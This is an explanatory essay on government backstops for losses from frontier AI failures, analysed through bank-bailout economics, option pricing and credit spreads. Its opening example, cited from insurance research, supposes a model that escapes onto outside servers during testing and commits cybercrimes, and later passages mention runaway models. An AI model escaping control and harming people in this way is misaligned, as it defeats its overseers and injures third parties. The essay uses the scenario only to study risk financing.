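# Government backstops for losses from frontier AI failures, and how the precision of their terms affects markets

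## What a government backstop is and which terms it can leave open

A government backstop is a public commitment to bear losses that private firms, their insurers or their lenders cannot or will not bear. Governments have made such commitments to banks, nuclear operators, insurers and shipowners. Some set figures and dates in a statute, while others are little more than a minister's assurance during a crisis. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop against losses too large for private insurers.

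As an example of a catastrophic AI risk, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model that escapes onto outside servers during testing and commits a string of serious cybercrimes before its developer stops it. If the damage came to $50 billion and the developer could raise only $20 billion by selling everything it owned (both figures are invented), $30 billion would be left unpaid. Limited liability caps the shareholders' loss at the value of their shares, so the companies and people harmed, along with any insurers that had covered them, would bear the rest unless the government stepped in.

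For the richest developers, the gap would appear only at a much larger loss. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on mid-2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but several start-ups probably could not. Some start-ups have grown a great deal since. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026. Yet Anthropic concedes in that filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

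### Legal forms

A government that wants to cover some of the missing $30 billion can choose among several legal forms, which differ in who gets paid.

| Form | What the government promises | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | To repay a debt if the borrower does not | The lender or depositor |
| Indemnity | To reimburse a firm for damages it owes to others | The liable firm, or its victims on its behalf |
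| Reinsurance | To pay part of the claims that fall on private insurers | The insurer |
| Liability cap with public compensation | To limit by law what victims can recover from the firm, and to pay them some or all of the rest | The victims |
| Emergency loan | To lend when private lenders refuse | The firm, which must repay |
| Capital injection | To buy new shares in the firm | The firm, which gives up part of its ownership |

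The party that receives the money is often not the one that gains most. A guarantee lowers the borrower's interest rate from the day the government signs it, even if the lender never makes a claim. A liability cap gives the developer no money but relieves it of a $30 billion debt. If the law caps liability without providing public compensation, the victims bear the loss, so the cap is not a backstop. An emergency loan of $30 billion would let the developer pay the victims in full but leave it with a debt it may never be able to repay.

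An indemnity covers only what the firm legally owes. Few US precedents settle whether the developer of a model or the business that deploys it is liable for the harm the model does (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). If a court held the business liable instead of the developer, the developer's indemnity would pay nothing.

Reinsurance depends on private insurers selling the underlying cover, and many are now excluding AI from their policies. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, prefers indemnity for another reason: without an insurer in between, the government can charge the developer directly for the risk it creates. But an insurer that keeps part of the loss has a motive to inspect the developer's safety work, and removing the insurer loses that benefit. Trout's later paper bases its argument on this motive.

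### The terms of a promise

Each of these forms needs terms, including a trigger, which is the event or official finding that makes the backstop pay. A statute could set the trigger at $20 billion of court-approved damages from a single incident, which anyone can check, or it could use a phrase such as "national AI emergency" and let officials decide what qualifies. Who decides also matters, because if a minister must certify the incident and has no deadline, victims cannot know whether or when the backstop will pay, even with a numerical trigger.

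A backstop can also leave open who benefits and which losses it covers. CSIS warns that one model's failure could cause thousands of losses at once among policyholders who have nothing else in common, so a promise that names only developers would leave out most of the businesses harmed. Even a written definition can leave the covered losses unclear. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites one private insurance form that defines AI as a system using "human-defined objectives" and another that covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". A lawyer could argue that a runaway model pursuing an aim nobody gave it falls outside the first definition. War-like acts are another difficulty, because Trout expects practically every existing policy to exclude them, and a foreign government's hackers might be steering the model.

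Two numbers fix the size of the promise. The retention is the first part of the loss, which the firm or its insurer must bear, and the limit is the most that the programme will pay. Programmes often stack cover in layers, and the attachment point of a layer is the size of loss at which that layer starts to pay. For a loss *L*, an attachment point *A* and a limit *K*, the government pays

*G* = min(max(*L* − *A*, 0), *K*).

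With *A* at $20 billion and *K* at $25 billion, the government pays $25 billion of a $50 billion loss, and $5 billion stays with the victims. The government pays nothing towards a loss of $18 billion. If the statute leaves *K* blank, the government may still pay $25 billion for this accident, but it could pay far more for the next one.

The price is what the beneficiary pays for protection, either before or after a loss. A price can be exact and still barely reflect risk. Trout recounts that the regulator in the American nuclear indemnity scheme set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully. Conditions are what the beneficiary must do to qualify or stay covered, such as passing a safety audit or admitting inspectors. If the terms require only that a developer act "responsibly", the parties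 will dispute what that means only after an accident.

An expiry date settles only part of a backstop's duration. Trout recommends one for any AI programme, together with steps that move more of the risk onto private firms as they become able to carry it. But a developer might train a model in 2027, release it in 2028 and see it cause damage in 2031. If the backstop expires in 2030, its terms need to specify which of those dates determines whether the loss is covered.

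### Precision, generosity and credibility

Precision of terms is the extent to which a backstop states all this in advance. It is separate from how much the government will pay. A statute might commit the government to pay 10 per cent of court-approved damages between $20 billion and $30 billion. It would specify every number but cost at most $1 billion. A president might instead say only that the country will stand behind the victims. If people put the chance of full payment at 40 per cent, and otherwise expect nothing, they expect on average $12 billion of the missing $30 billion.

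People may also doubt a precise promise. Suppose a statute promises the whole $30 billion and specifies what triggers payment and which victims it covers, but the legislature has set no money aside and must vote on it after the accident. People who think there is a one in five chance that the legislature will approve the money expect $6 billion, half of what they expect from the president's vague statement.

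Lenders may also expect more than a law's stated cap of, say, $25 billion because they doubt the government will keep to it. Trout holds that governments cannot credibly commit to refusing a bailout of a critical sector or relief to the victims of a major disaster. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that suited the government beforehand no longer suits it once a crisis comes. Trout asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and "cannot" is probably too strong for every government and every firm. When markets expect a rescue that no law or contract promises, the result is called an implicit guarantee. Officials sometimes deliberately leave markets unsure whether a rescue would come, a practice known as constructive ambiguity.

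### Third-party losses and investment losses

The $50 billion in the example is third-party loss, meaning harm to people or firms outside the developer caused by a failure or misuse of its system. The term here includes harm to the developer's customers, although Trout categorizes accidents that harm customers separately from those that harm strangers.

An AI company can also collapse without harming anyone in this way. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some point in 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Much of its infrastructure cost is fixed, while its revenue varies with use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the same filing that slower growth than the company expects could strain its cash and make default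 more likely. If that happened, shareholders, lenders and suppliers would bear an investment loss.

Investors took a risk in the hope of a return, and securities law obliged the company to warn them about it. A hospital whose records a runaway model destroyed was offered neither a return nor a warning. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes this imbalance and calls for a second prospectus addressed to the public. The usual argument for covering investors is that their losses would spread through banks and suppliers to people who had not chosen to take the risk.

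A government promise to cover victims' losses can also benefit the developer's lenders, because both groups are paid from the same assets. Suppose the developer with $20 billion owes $10 billion to lenders who hold no collateral, in addition to the $50 billion it owes victims. Each creditor recovers a third of its claim, so the lenders get about $3.3 billion. If the government pays the victims $30 billion, their remaining claim falls to $20 billion, the recovery rate rises to two thirds, and the lenders get about $6.7 billion. The government can prevent this gain by taking over the victims' claims for the amount it pays them, which lawyers call subrogation. It then claims $30 billion from the developer alongside the other creditors, and the lenders again get about $3.3 billion. If the backstop's terms leave subrogation open, lenders have to guess which amount they would recover.

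Investors have other reasons to read a promise to victims as a promise to themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that both companies were considering using investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. A government facing such an incident would have to deal with injured people and struggling AI companies at the same time, and investors may doubt that it would help only the injured. Conversely, if a minister promises to keep AI companies in business, a hospital may conclude that somebody will always be there to pay its claim. This evidence does not measure how far market participants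 draw these conclusions.

### Judgment-proof firms, moral hazard and charity hazard

A backstop also affects how much care a developer takes, and developers already have too little reason to take care. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of the $50 billion accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. It is worth buying because it saves society 3 per cent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. But the developer with $20 billion cannot lose more than it has, so it would save only $0.6 billion and skips the precaution. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because it owns too little to pay the damages it may cause, so the threat of those damages does not deter it. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of this effect.

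Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else will bear part of the loss. A developer with $100 billion would buy the precaution because it stands to lose the full $50 billion. If the government gives it a free indemnity for losses above $20 billion, its saving from the precaution also drops to $0.6 billion. In this example, the same indemnity changes nothing for the poorer developer, which would never have paid more than $20 billion.

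Charity hazard is the fall in care, or in insurance buying, that comes from expecting government aid after a disaster, and it can arise without a contract. If the board of the rich developer thinks there are two chances in three that the government would pay everything above $20 billion, it expects the developer to bear $30 billion on average. The precaution then saves the developer $0.9 billion, less than its $1 billion cost, so the board declines it. The absence of a written backstop therefore does not by itself keep firms careful. Trout argues that the explicit American programmes for nuclear and terrorism losses reduced charity hazard by leading firms to buy more private insurance, though he also cites evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful.

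A fee that varies with the risk can restore the incentive. If the government covers the $30 billion above the poorer developer's means and charges the expected cost, the fee is $1.2 billion without the precaution and $0.3 billion with it. The precaution then saves the developer $0.9 billion on the fee and $0.6 billion on its own share, a total of $1.5 billion, so the developer buys it. This works only if the government can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and the scheme is compulsory, since a judgment-proof firm has no reason to pay for protection against debts it would escape in bankruptcy.

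These calculations leave out future profits, which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose along with its current assets. Trout, drawing on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, notes that this can lead a firm to take more care, even more than is efficient. For a company like Anthropic, which investors expect to value at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News, future profits are most of what the owners could lose. A rescue that lets existing shareholders keep their stakes removes part of this incentive to take care. The same model predicts that a firm will take very little care if it fears weak profits more than an accident.

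Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in frontier AI, and that other pressures, including the race for market share, probably matter more. His conclusion depends on a figure of $20 billion, which is the most cover insurers can sell, not an estimate of the harm AI might cause. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These insurers have a commercial interest in high estimates, and Trout also works for an AI insurer. But at the upper end of that range, even a developer with $131 billion could be unable to pay.

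## How lenders and investors price a promise of rescue

### A guarantee as a put option

A put option is a contract that lets its holder sell an asset at an agreed price, however little the asset is worth by then. *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) treats public guarantees as put options. If a borrower fails, a lender with a government guarantee can in effect hand the firm's assets to the government and receive the full debt in return. In market language, the government has "written" the option, meaning it has taken on the duty to buy.

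Suppose that all the firm's debt falls due on one date. The government then pays

*G* = max(*F* − *V*, 0),

where *F* is the amount the firm owes and *V* is what its assets are worth on that date. If the firm owes $10 billion and has assets of $7 billion, the government pays $3 billion. If the assets are worth $10 billion or more, it pays nothing. A lender without a guarantee bears the same shortfall itself and charges interest for doing so.

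The option becomes more valuable as the firm takes more risk. If the firm owes $10 billion and its assets will be worth either $14 billion or $10 billion, with equal probability, the government never has to pay on its guarantee. If the managers switch to projects that will leave assets of either $18 billion or $6 billion, the average is still $12 billion, but the government now pays $4 billion half the time, or $2 billion on average. The owners gain that amount, because their average share rises from $2 billion to $4 billion. More debt also makes the option more valuable. If the firm keeps the safer projects but borrows another $2 billion and pays it out to its owners, the government pays $1 billion on average.

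Real assets can end up at any value, so Merton needed a way to weigh all the possibilities. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, he showed that the standard option formula of Fischer Black and Myron Scholes gives the cost of insuring bank deposits. For a guarantee it reads

*P* = *F*e^(−*rT*) N(−*d*₂) − *V*₀ N(−*d*₁),

with *d*₁ = [ln(*V*₀/*F*) + (*r* + σ²/2)*T*] / (σ√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − σ√*T*.

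Here *P* is the value of the guarantee today, *V*₀ is the present value of the firm's assets, *T* is the number of years until the debt falls due and *r* is the safe interest rate. The volatility σ measures how widely the assets' yearly returns vary. N(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*.

If a firm has assets of $12 billion with volatility of 10 per cent, debt of $10 billion due in a year, and the interest rate is zero, the guarantee is worth about $15 million. Raising volatility to 30 per cent increases its value to about $544 million. Raising the debt to $11 billion instead, with volatility still at 10 per cent, increases it to about $122 million. The formula assumes that asset values move smoothly, which is more realistic for a bank's loan book than for an AI developer that one accident could ruin in a day.

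### A written and an unwritten promise

The extra interest that a borrower pays over a safe borrower is its credit spread, which markets quote in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Leaving aside any reward for bearing risk, the fair yearly spread is

*s* = *p* × *λ* × (1 − *q* × *c*),

where *p* is the chance that the borrower defaults during the year and *λ* is the share of the loan that the lender loses if nobody helps. The promise covers a share *c* of that loss, and lenders put a probability *q* on the government keeping it. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, uses the same arithmetic for a rescue that repays lenders in full.

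Suppose a borrower has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting each year, and the lender would lose 60 per cent of the loan in a default. Without a promise of rescue, the fair spread is 2 per cent of 60 per cent, which is 1.2 per cent, or 120 basis points. On a $1 billion loan, that is $12 million a year. If the government promises in writing to cover half the loss, and lenders trust it completely, the spread falls to 60 basis points. An unwritten promise to cover the whole loss has the same effect if lenders see a 50 per cent chance that the government will keep it.

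Now suppose the government refuses to rescue another borrower in a similar position, and lenders conclude that it would refuse here too. Their belief *q* in the unwritten promise drops to zero and the spread doubles overnight to 120 basis points, although nothing about the borrower's business has changed. The same happens to every borrower whose lenders relied on the same belief. A borrower renewing $10 billion of debt would pay an extra $60 million a year. The borrower with the written promise still pays 60 basis points, because its lenders were not guessing what the government would do.

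Before 2008, large financial firms had something close to an unwritten promise of rescue. According to the economist Darrell Duffie, creditors competed to lend to them at very thin spreads, apparently because they believed the government would not let such firms fail. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008.

The example leaves out risk premiums, the extra return that lenders demand for losses that come when everyone else is losing money too. If they price a 2 per cent chance of default as though it were 3 per cent, the unprotected spread is 180 basis points and each promise lowers it to 90. A cautious lender would probably also prefer the written promise, because after a default it leaves a certain loss of 30 per cent, while the unwritten one leaves a loss of either nothing or 60 per cent. A numerical example about bank shares in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig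 and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) shows a small effect in this direction. Insurance against a crash cost slightly more with an uncertain bailout than the average of its prices with and without one.

Delay also reduces the value of a guarantee. If the government takes two years to pay the written half and adds no interest, and the lender could have earned 5 per cent a year elsewhere, the payment is worth about 27 per cent of the loan instead of 30. The fair spread is then about 66 basis points. The guarantor may also run short of money, a risk that option models of deposit insurance ignore, as Episcopos points out in *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk*. In the formula, this risk would put *q* below one even for a written promise.

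The chance of default can change too. In Falasconi's model, a bank whose lenders lose faith in a rescue pays more to borrow, so it borrows less and becomes safer. If its chance of default fell to 1.5 per cent, the spread in the example would settle at 90 basis points. A panic could instead raise the chance of default by leaving firms unable to renew their loans. If it doubled to 4 per cent, even the borrower with the written promise would pay 120 basis points, because the government has fixed only the share of the loss that lenders bear.

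### Comparing firms and credit ratings

Researchers can observe a spread but not the beliefs about default and rescue behind it. A spread of 60 basis points could reflect a 2 per cent chance of default with a 50 per cent chance of rescue, or a 1 per cent chance of default with no chance of rescue. The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, a think-tank review, concludes that every attempt to measure the cost of such beliefs has potential weaknesses in method.

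One approach compares firms that investors expect the government to save with similar firms that it might let fail. Kelly and colleagues did this with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, so their price tracks the credit spread. They collected prices for 81 financial companies and 411 others, and subtracted the price predicted from each company's debt, share price and volatility. The remainder was lower for larger financial firms, and this discount grew steeply during the crisis. Large companies outside finance had no such discount.

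The same researchers found a similar pattern in put options on individual shares. After they adjusted for risk and debt, crash insurance during the crisis cost 0.52 cents less per dollar insured on the largest tenth of financial firms than on the rest. Before the crisis, the difference was close to zero.

Comparing the interest that large and small banks pay can overstate the value of a guarantee, because size has other benefits. Lenders may accept lower interest from a large bank because its loans are spread over more regions or its bonds are easier to sell. Large companies outside finance get no such discount, which makes size alone a weaker explanation, but big banks may still have advantages of their own in a crisis. The comparison can also understate the guarantee's value, because lenders may expect some help for smaller banks too.

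Credit ratings offer another measure. Rating agencies often grade a bank twice, once on its own strength and once with the outside support they expect it to receive. The difference is called the uplift. If bonds with the lower grade usually pay 120 basis points and bonds with the higher grade pay 60, a researcher would value the expected support at 60 basis points. But the uplift depends on the agency's opinion, which investors may not share and the agency may be slow to revise. Some of the uplift may also reflect support expected from a rich parent company rather than the government.

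### Option prices and sector-wide guarantees

A government may be willing to let one bank fail but not all of them. Kelly and colleagues looked for this kind of guarantee by comparing two ways to insure bank shares against a crash. An investor can buy a separate put option on each bank, a set they call the basket, or a single put on an index of the whole sector.

Suppose two banks' shares trade at $100 each. A basket of put options, one on each share, pays whatever either share loses below $70, and a put option on the index pays whatever the pair loses below a total of $140. If one share falls to $30 while the other rises to $110, the basket pays $40 and the index put pays nothing. If both fall to $30, the basket and the index put each pay $80. Now suppose the government keeps the pair's total from falling below $120. If both shares stop at $60, the basket and the index put each pay only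 $20, but the basket still pays $40 when a single bank collapses as in the first case. The expectation of such a rescue should therefore lower the price of the index put more than the price of the basket.

The put spread is the difference in price, per dollar insured, between options on a sector fund and options on the individual shares in it. The data are daily prices from January 2003 to June 2009, mainly for one-year options, and cover nine sector funds that together make up the S&P 500. For financial companies, the spread averaged 1.4 cents before August 2007 and 4.6 cents afterwards. It never exceeded 3.3 cents before the crisis, but reached 12.4 cents on 9 March 2009.

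To find out whether ordinary risk could explain this, they first used the Black–Scholes formula. In that model

put spread = *P*(σ) − *P*(√*ρ* × σ),

where *P* is now the price of a put at a given volatility, σ is the volatility of a typical share in the sector and *ρ* is the correlation between shares. If all the shares move together, *ρ* is one and the spread disappears, because the index is then as risky as any single share. Average correlation among financial shares rose from 0.49 to 0.67 in the crisis, which should have narrowed the spread, while higher volatility should have widened it. Together the two changes predicted a rise of 1.3 cents, against an actual rise of 3.2.

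A richer model that allowed for sudden jumps in share prices did worse, predicting a rise of 0.6 cents. Greater fear among investors does not explain the rise either, because it raises the price of insurance against a general crash but not against the failure of one bank, and so should narrow the spread. When the researchers added a government floor under the sector's losses, the model produced a rise of 2.8 cents. The best fit put the floor at a 36 per cent fall over the life of a one-year option.

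Removing the floor from the model, with everything else unchanged, raised the price of insuring the sector from 7.2 to 26.6 cents per dollar, which implies that the guarantee cut the price by 73 per cent. The average benefit to the sector's shareholders was $282 billion, or 16.4 per cent of the value of their shares. Shareholders gained even though governments usually say that they are protecting creditors.

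Kelly and colleagues call these estimates coarse, and the dollar figure does depend heavily on the model. An earlier version of the work, *Too-Systemic-To-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2011), attributed as much as half of the financial sector's value to the guarantee. The floor is also hard to reconcile with the 83.4 per cent of its value that the fund tracking the sector lost in the 20 months after June 2007. If investors did count on a limit of 36 per cent a year, they were wrong.

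Anything else that makes insurance on a whole sector unusually cheap could be mistaken for the effect of a guarantee. Investors might have feared that sellers of index puts would be unable to pay in a general collapse, but a well-funded clearing house backed the contracts. Regulators banned short selling of financial shares, which can distort option prices, but the ban lasted only about three weeks and exempted option dealers. Index puts on the sector also became easier to trade in the crisis, which should have made them more expensive.

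Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2019) raise a more serious challenge in *The leverage effect and the basket-index put spread*. As a bank's assets lose value, its debt grows relative to the value of its shares, and the shares become more volatile. Kelly and colleagues' models specify the behaviour of share prices directly and do not derive this effect from the bank's assets and debts. Part of the spread may therefore reflect the banks' heavy borrowing, so the $282 billion is weak evidence of the guarantee's size, even if a guarantee existed.

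The collapse of technology shares after March 2000 is a useful comparison because nobody had reason to expect a bailout. The sector fund fell 82.3 per cent, almost as far as finance would later. The put spread averaged 5.6 cents, slightly less than the 6.1 cents that Black–Scholes predicted, so there was no excess to attribute to a guarantee. The estimate for technology was also zero in the 2003–2009 sample. Both results predate frontier AI companies, but they suggest that investors did not always assume a large, falling sector would be rescued. But technology companies typically carry far less debt than banks, so the comparison does not settle the objection about leverage.

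Option prices can mislead anyone who uses them to judge risk. If investors expect the government to rescue a sector that is heading for collapse, options that insure against its losses may become cheaper even as the risk of collapse grows.

### Announcements

An event study measures how a price moves in the days around an announcement and subtracts the movement the researcher would have expected without it. Kelly and colleagues recount an early example, which examined a list of banks that an American regulator declared too big to fail in 1984. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw estimated that shareholders of the listed banks gained and shareholders of banks left off the list lost.

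Kelly and colleagues applied the method to 14 announcements in 2008 and 2009, of which they expected seven to raise shareholders' hopes of a bailout and seven to lower them. After subtracting the put spread that their jump model predicted and any change in other sectors, they found that the financial spread rose over the next five days by an average of 0.75 cents (31 per cent of its average level) after the encouraging announcements and fell by 0.89 cents (38 per cent) after the discouraging ones.

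Whether news of a rescue is good depends on what an investor holds. The researchers classed the American government's decision in October 2008 to buy up to $250 billion of preferred shares in financial institutions as discouraging, because it diluted existing shareholders, and the spread fell by 2.8 cents. A bank's lenders could have welcomed the same news. The researchers had to judge for themselves whether each event was encouraging or discouraging. They counted the request for public money for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as encouraging, and the plan to take control of them two months later as discouraging.

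Lehman's failure suggests that refusing a rescue can strengthen investors' belief in the next one if the refusal does enough damage. The put spread fell at first, as it should if investors had lost faith in a rescue. But the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day, and the spread rose as the turmoil convinced investors that more bailouts would follow.

In an event study, the effect of a promise can be hard to separate from the effect of the bad news that prompted it, since a government that announces emergency help also reveals that it is worried. If investors expected the announcement, prices will have moved before the period studied. Other events in the same few days can also move prices. The largest rise, 2.9 cents, followed the launch in March 2009 of a programme to finance investors in loan-backed securities. The announcement gave a date for the first payments, but it also offered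 easier terms than planned, and new help for AIG came at about the same time, so the effect of the added detail can't be isolated.

### Recent estimates for large banks

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) provides the best recent estimate of how likely investors think a bank bailout is. It fits a model of bank value to the accounts of six very large American banks and the market prices of their debt, shares and options. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), prices before the 2008 crisis implied about a 95 per cent chance that the government would protect such a bank's creditors from loss if it became insolvent. After the crisis, that chance fell to around 90 per cent and eventually to as low as 80. On average, the model still puts the chance of a bailout at roughly 87 per cent.

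Berndt and colleagues also find that the banks' cost of borrowing from professional lenders rose by about 170 per cent, after allowing for the risk of insolvency. The formula for the spread shows how a small change in belief can have such a large effect. The borrower in the example pays 6 basis points when the chance of full rescue is 95 per cent and 15.6 when it is 87 per cent, an increase of 160 per cent. Lenders who are almost certain of a rescue charge so little that a slight doubt can more than double the spread.

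Falasconi reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, using data on 48 banks. He estimates each bank's chance of default from the prices of put options that pay out almost only if its shares collapse, then divides the price of a credit default swap on the bank by that chance. The result is the share of their money that lenders expect to lose in a default, which averaged about 11 per cent in 2000–2007 and about 21 per cent in 2010–2019.

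Lenders might expect larger losses because they doubt a rescue or because a failed bank's assets would fetch less. Falasconi separates these causes with a model in which weaker business raises both spreads and the chance of default. Doubt about a rescue also raises spreads, but it leads banks to borrow less and so default less often. After 2010, the chance of default returned to its earlier level while spreads stayed high. He estimates that lower odds of rescue raised spreads by 28 basis points and weaker business raised them by 18, while tighter capital rules lowered them by about 12, for a net rise of 34.

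Falasconi's method assumes that governments never rescue shareholders, but Kelly and colleagues believe investors were counting on such rescues. If a rescue can save the shares after a steep fall, some puts pay out without a default, and his estimate of the chance of default is too high. He argues that this would make his estimates of lenders' losses too low, so it could not explain the increase in those losses. That is convincing only if the error was about the same size in both periods. If shareholders had more hope of rescue before 2008, the method would understate the earlier losses more than the later ones, and the true increase would be smaller than he reports.

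## Arguments for and against leaving rescue terms open

Lenders who are sure of a rescue stop charging for risk, so a government that wants them to keep watching a firm has a reason to leave them unsure. A promise never to help would work even better if everyone believed it, but few people would.

Suppose a bank's failure would cost the country $5 billion and a rescue would cost $3 billion. The chance of failure is 1 per cent a year if bankers expect no rescue, but 4 per cent if they expect one, because they take less care. A policy of refusing rescues therefore costs the country an average of $50 million a year, while a policy of rescuing costs $120 million, so the government would like to promise that it will refuse. But once the bank is failing, a rescue is $2 billion cheaper than letting it fail, so the government rescues it. Bankers can foresee this, so they ignore the promise. This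 is the problem of time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977.

### Why firms take the same risks

Writers since Walter Bagehot in 1873 have applied the problem to a single bank. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, apply it to a whole sector. In their model, banks invest in long projects and decide how much cash to keep back. In a crisis, every project needs new money to continue. A bank can borrow part of it against the project's later income, and its cash must cover the rest. The cash it needs for each dollar invested is

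*x* = 1 − *ρ*₀/*R*,

where *ρ*₀ is the part of the later income that lenders can claim and *R* is what a borrower repays per dollar borrowed during the crisis. The normal value of *R* is 1. A lower value represents anything that makes borrowing cheaper for banks, including a public guarantee of their debts.

If lenders can claim 90 cents, the bank needs 10 cents of cash at the normal rate, about 5 cents if the government lowers *R* to 0.95, and nothing at 0.90. Keeping cash means investing less. With a one in five chance of a crisis and 10 cents of safe income per dollar invested, a banker with $1 billion can invest $5 billion while keeping enough cash to survive a crisis without help, or about $5.6 billion while keeping none. A banker who is confident of very cheap credit in a crisis will keep no cash.

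When the government offers banks cheap credit, the public pays for a subsidy that grows with the amount the banks borrow. The credit also reaches firms the government did not mean to help, some of which spend it on worthless projects, and it damages the government's credibility. Farhi and Tirole treat these other costs as roughly fixed, however many banks need help. Suppose they total $10 billion, and saving each bank is worth $2 billion after the subsidy. The government would let three banks fail, because saving them is worth only $6 billion, but it would rescue eight, because saving them is worth $16 billion.

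Each bank in the model therefore does best by copying the rest, because it will fail alone if it takes risks while the others are careful, and it gives up profit for nothing if it stays careful while the others take risks. Banks even choose investments that will go wrong at the same time, whereas standard finance theory predicts that a firm would rather do well when others do badly. Breaking large banks into small ones does not help, because the government responds to the total damage. Paying failing banks directly does not help either, as long as officials cannot tell which banks are really in distress.

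In Farhi and Tirole's model, no rescue terms are written down, but bankers work out what would trigger a rescue from the government's interests. Leaving the terms unwritten therefore gives little protection when those interests are plain. Farhi and Tirole recommend setting a rule before the crisis that either requires a minimum amount of cash or caps short-term debt. If such regulation is costly, they would apply it only to the institutions that officials would be most tempted to save.

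### Rescuing some banks and not others

Central banks have often preferred constructive ambiguity about which banks they would save. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, looked for a justification by weighing the costs and benefits of rescue by a lender of last resort. This lender, usually a central bank, lends to troubled banks when nobody else will. A rescue avoids the wider damage of a failure, but it also repays lenders whom deposit insurance does not cover. This acts as free insurance for them and makes the bank's funding too cheap.

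If the central bank cannot commit to a policy in advance, it decides each case as it arises, and banks arrange their borrowing to get as much as possible from the rescue they expect. If it can commit, its best policy for many banks is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Only banks with little uninsured debt would qualify for help, and only some of those would get it. If lenders knew that half of the qualifying banks would be saved, they would charge the borrower in the earlier example 60 basis points instead of 120, so the rate would still partly reflect the borrower's risk.

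The result has exceptions. The central bank should always rescue a bank whose failure would do too much damage. Where uninsured lenders strongly discipline a bank, the condition may be reversed, so that a bank qualifies for rescue only if it has enough uninsured debt.

Freixas rejects the usual defence of ambiguity, that banks would exploit a policy if they knew it, because rational bankers will work out the policy whether or not anyone announces it. Bagehot wanted the central bank to announce its policy. Freixas cites Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker's sample of 104 failing banks, of which the authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. A banker guided by that record would put the chance of rescue at about 70 per cent without any official having stated it.

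Eijffinger and Nijskens (2012), in *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, study how much a bank would set aside if it faced such a lottery. In their model, the bank chooses its capital *k* (the owners' money) and its liquid reserves *l*, both as shares of its size. It puts everything except the reserves into a risky investment that pays off with probability *p*. Depositors then withdraw a random share of their money. If the reserves don't cover the withdrawals, the bank needs help from a regulator, because it cannot borrow from other banks.

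Refusing help costs society an amount *c*. Helping costs something only if the investment later fails, in which case the regulator loses its loan and society bears *c* anyway. The average loan that a bank in trouble needs is (1 − *k* − *l*)/2. Refusing and helping therefore cost the same on average when

*c* = (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *k* − *l*)/2 + *c*],

which rearranges to *k* + *l* = 1 − 2*pc*/(1 − *p*).

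In the paper's numerical example, the investment succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a failure costs society a tenth of the bank's size. The formula then gives a combined 53 per cent for capital and reserves, compared with legal minimums of 5 per cent each. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are far from those of a real bank.

The only stable outcome is for the regulator to rescue the bank some of the time. If the regulator always helped, the bank would have no reason to hold more than the minimum. If it said it would never help, the bank would protect itself so well that a rescue would cost little, and the regulator would no longer want to refuse. A penalty for using the rescue makes the bank hold more capital and also makes rescue more likely. The bank is less cautious when its failure would do more harm to society. If the social cost of failure rises from 10 to 15 per cent of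 the bank's size, the total of capital and reserves falls from 53 to 30 per cent.

All this assumes that the regulator can commit to its lottery. Eijffinger and Nijskens suggest that a legal mandate, accountability and reputation could make this possible, but they do not model how. Commitment is difficult because helping and refusing cost the same only on average. Once the regulator knows that a bank needs only a small loan, helping costs less than refusing, whatever the result of the lottery. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials drew lots, so officials could help every time and claim that chance had decided it.

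Eijffinger and Nijskens also report an opposing argument, by Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy-Yeyati, that a clear promise of rescue can make banks more careful. A bank that expects to survive bad luck has more future profit to lose by being reckless, and in Cordella and Levy-Yeyati's model this effect outweighs the moral hazard.

### Waiting to see who else fails

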